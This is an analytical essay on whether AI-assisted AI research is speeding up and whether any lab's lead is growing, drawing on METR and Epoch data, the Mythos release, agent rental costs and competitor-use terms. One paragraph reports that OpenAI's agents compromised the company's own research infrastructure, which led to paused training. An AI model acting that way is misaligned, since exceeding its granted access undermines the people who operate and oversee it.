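Hanson asked in 2011 whether machines would acquire human abilities suddenly or gradually. For AI research, the answer depends on which models one looks at. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. A single jump does not explain the internal models in METR's data, because they kept improving at the faster pace.

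A jump and a steeper slope may both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. The jump could be due to model size alone, since Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Anthropic's earlier ones, rather than to AI crossing a threshold in research ability.

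Progress across the industry had also sped up once already, when reasoning models arrived, and this had little to do with AI researchers. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that did not reason at length. It describes both a one-off jump and a faster trend. Many laboratories soon had reasoning models, so the benefit spread.

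This complicates METR's comparison, because its earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025, begins six months before any reasoning model existed. If progress in that period was slow partly because it began without reasoning models, some of the later acceleration is due to them. METR does acknowledge that its estimate could be too high if the historical rate was unusually slow.

Measures of automation can also make gradual progress look sudden. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Claude counts as leading a task only if it does most of the work from a broad instruction. An AI whose contribution to a task grew gradually from 45% to 55% would therefore go from not leading the task to leading it. OpenAI's success rates, which have no such cutoff at half the work, roughly doubled or tripled over seven months.

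The measurements look more like gradual progress that has sped up than like AI suddenly starting to do research. Even so, if AI's ability doubled every three months, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of choosing experiments, a team with a two-month lead would have AI with 1.6 times the ability of its rival's.

### Mythos Preview and internal use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to some forty other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix security flaws.

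Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, according to its system card, the document that describes its testing. This gave the company six weeks of entirely private use. On 9 June, fifteen weeks after that use began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

Project Glasswing's partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models. But they were given the model only for security work, so Google could use it to find a flaw in a web browser but not to design the next Gemini.

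A comparable model from another company arrived sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, just over eight weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, and the UK's AI Security Institute found the two models about equally capable on its hacking tests. OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 earlier. In June Epoch AI judged Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That estimate doesn't show how far Mythos was ahead of its nearest rival. These results also cover hacking rather than AI research, for which nobody published an equally direct comparison.

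Suppose Mythos made Anthropic's progress 50% faster, and no rival had a comparable model for eight weeks. Anthropic would have gained four weeks on its rivals. If they had sped up by the same amount with their own unreleased models, Anthropic would have gained nothing. A single four-week gain is unlikely to decide a race, but the gains would add up if the same company were first with every generation of models.

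A laboratory can't always use its best model freely, either. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and paused trial-and-error training on its latest models for two weeks. After signs in August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted it to more secure systems. The computing used for trial-and-error training of Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models, so the work continued with weaker AI.

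### Renting an AI researcher

Once a model is on sale, any team can rent as many copies as it can afford, as Hanson expected. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices. That comes to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days, so a rival with a hundred researchers would need $60 million a year to match that use. A large company can afford this, but most universities and start-ups can't. OpenAI pays only for the computing, leaving aside Hanson's point about opportunity cost.

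The seller's terms are a greater obstacle. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to develop models that compete with its own, and Google's terms for developers contain a similar rule. A rival laboratory that obeys these terms can use a rented model for accounting or its website, but not for the work that would help it catch up.

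Anthropic has enforced the rule against its largest competitor. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's technical staff were using its coding tools. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety testing. OpenAI said that evaluating other companies' systems is standard practice.

Such rules are hard to enforce against anyone less conspicuous. A programmer at a rival laboratory who asks for help with a training script looks much like a programmer at a bank who asks for the same thing, and a company can work through intermediaries. Open-weight models come without most of these restrictions, but a team that uses one gets a weaker AI researcher.

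The leading laboratories hardly need to rent AI from one another, because each has capable AI of its own. Noam Brown of OpenAI told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. By Naam's figures, the length of task that agents at Google reliably finish is within about a third of the figure at OpenAI, though the two companies may measure it differently. Yudkowsky's picture of rivals with only human brains better fits a team that has no strong model and is not allowed to use anyone else's.

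### Whether any lead has widened

There is no good measurement of whether one laboratory's lead has grown since AI began to do a large part of the research. METR's assessment compares Anthropic with its own past. OpenAI counts successful tasks, while Anthropic estimates the share of work that Claude leads, so their figures can't be compared. Each company also keeps its own version of the capabilities index, and OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) has a section on OpenAI's version. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in March that most available data came from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI does.

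Public scores allow a rough check. dprkay reads the recent trend in METR's graph as 29 points a year. If Anthropic had kept up that pace for a year while its rivals stayed at Epoch AI's 14, it would have gained 15 points on them, more than a year of their progress. The two scales may not quite match, but a change that large would be hard to overlook, and the released models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close competitors in November 2026. Either the rivals have sped up too, Anthropic was catching up for part of the year, or the difference is in models that no outsider can test.

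The lead could change hands quickly before AI did much of the research. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score from OpenAI at the end of March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. If one laboratory kept the top score for a year or more, with a growing margin, that would be the clearest public sign that being ahead had begun to help a laboratory get further ahead.

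To detect such a change sooner, someone would have to give every laboratory's best internal model the same tests on the same date, and repeat them every few months. METR's work at Anthropic came closest to this, but Anthropic redacted much of it because it contained information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about that, its rivals still lack something they could use, and publishing the evidence for its lead would help them catch up.
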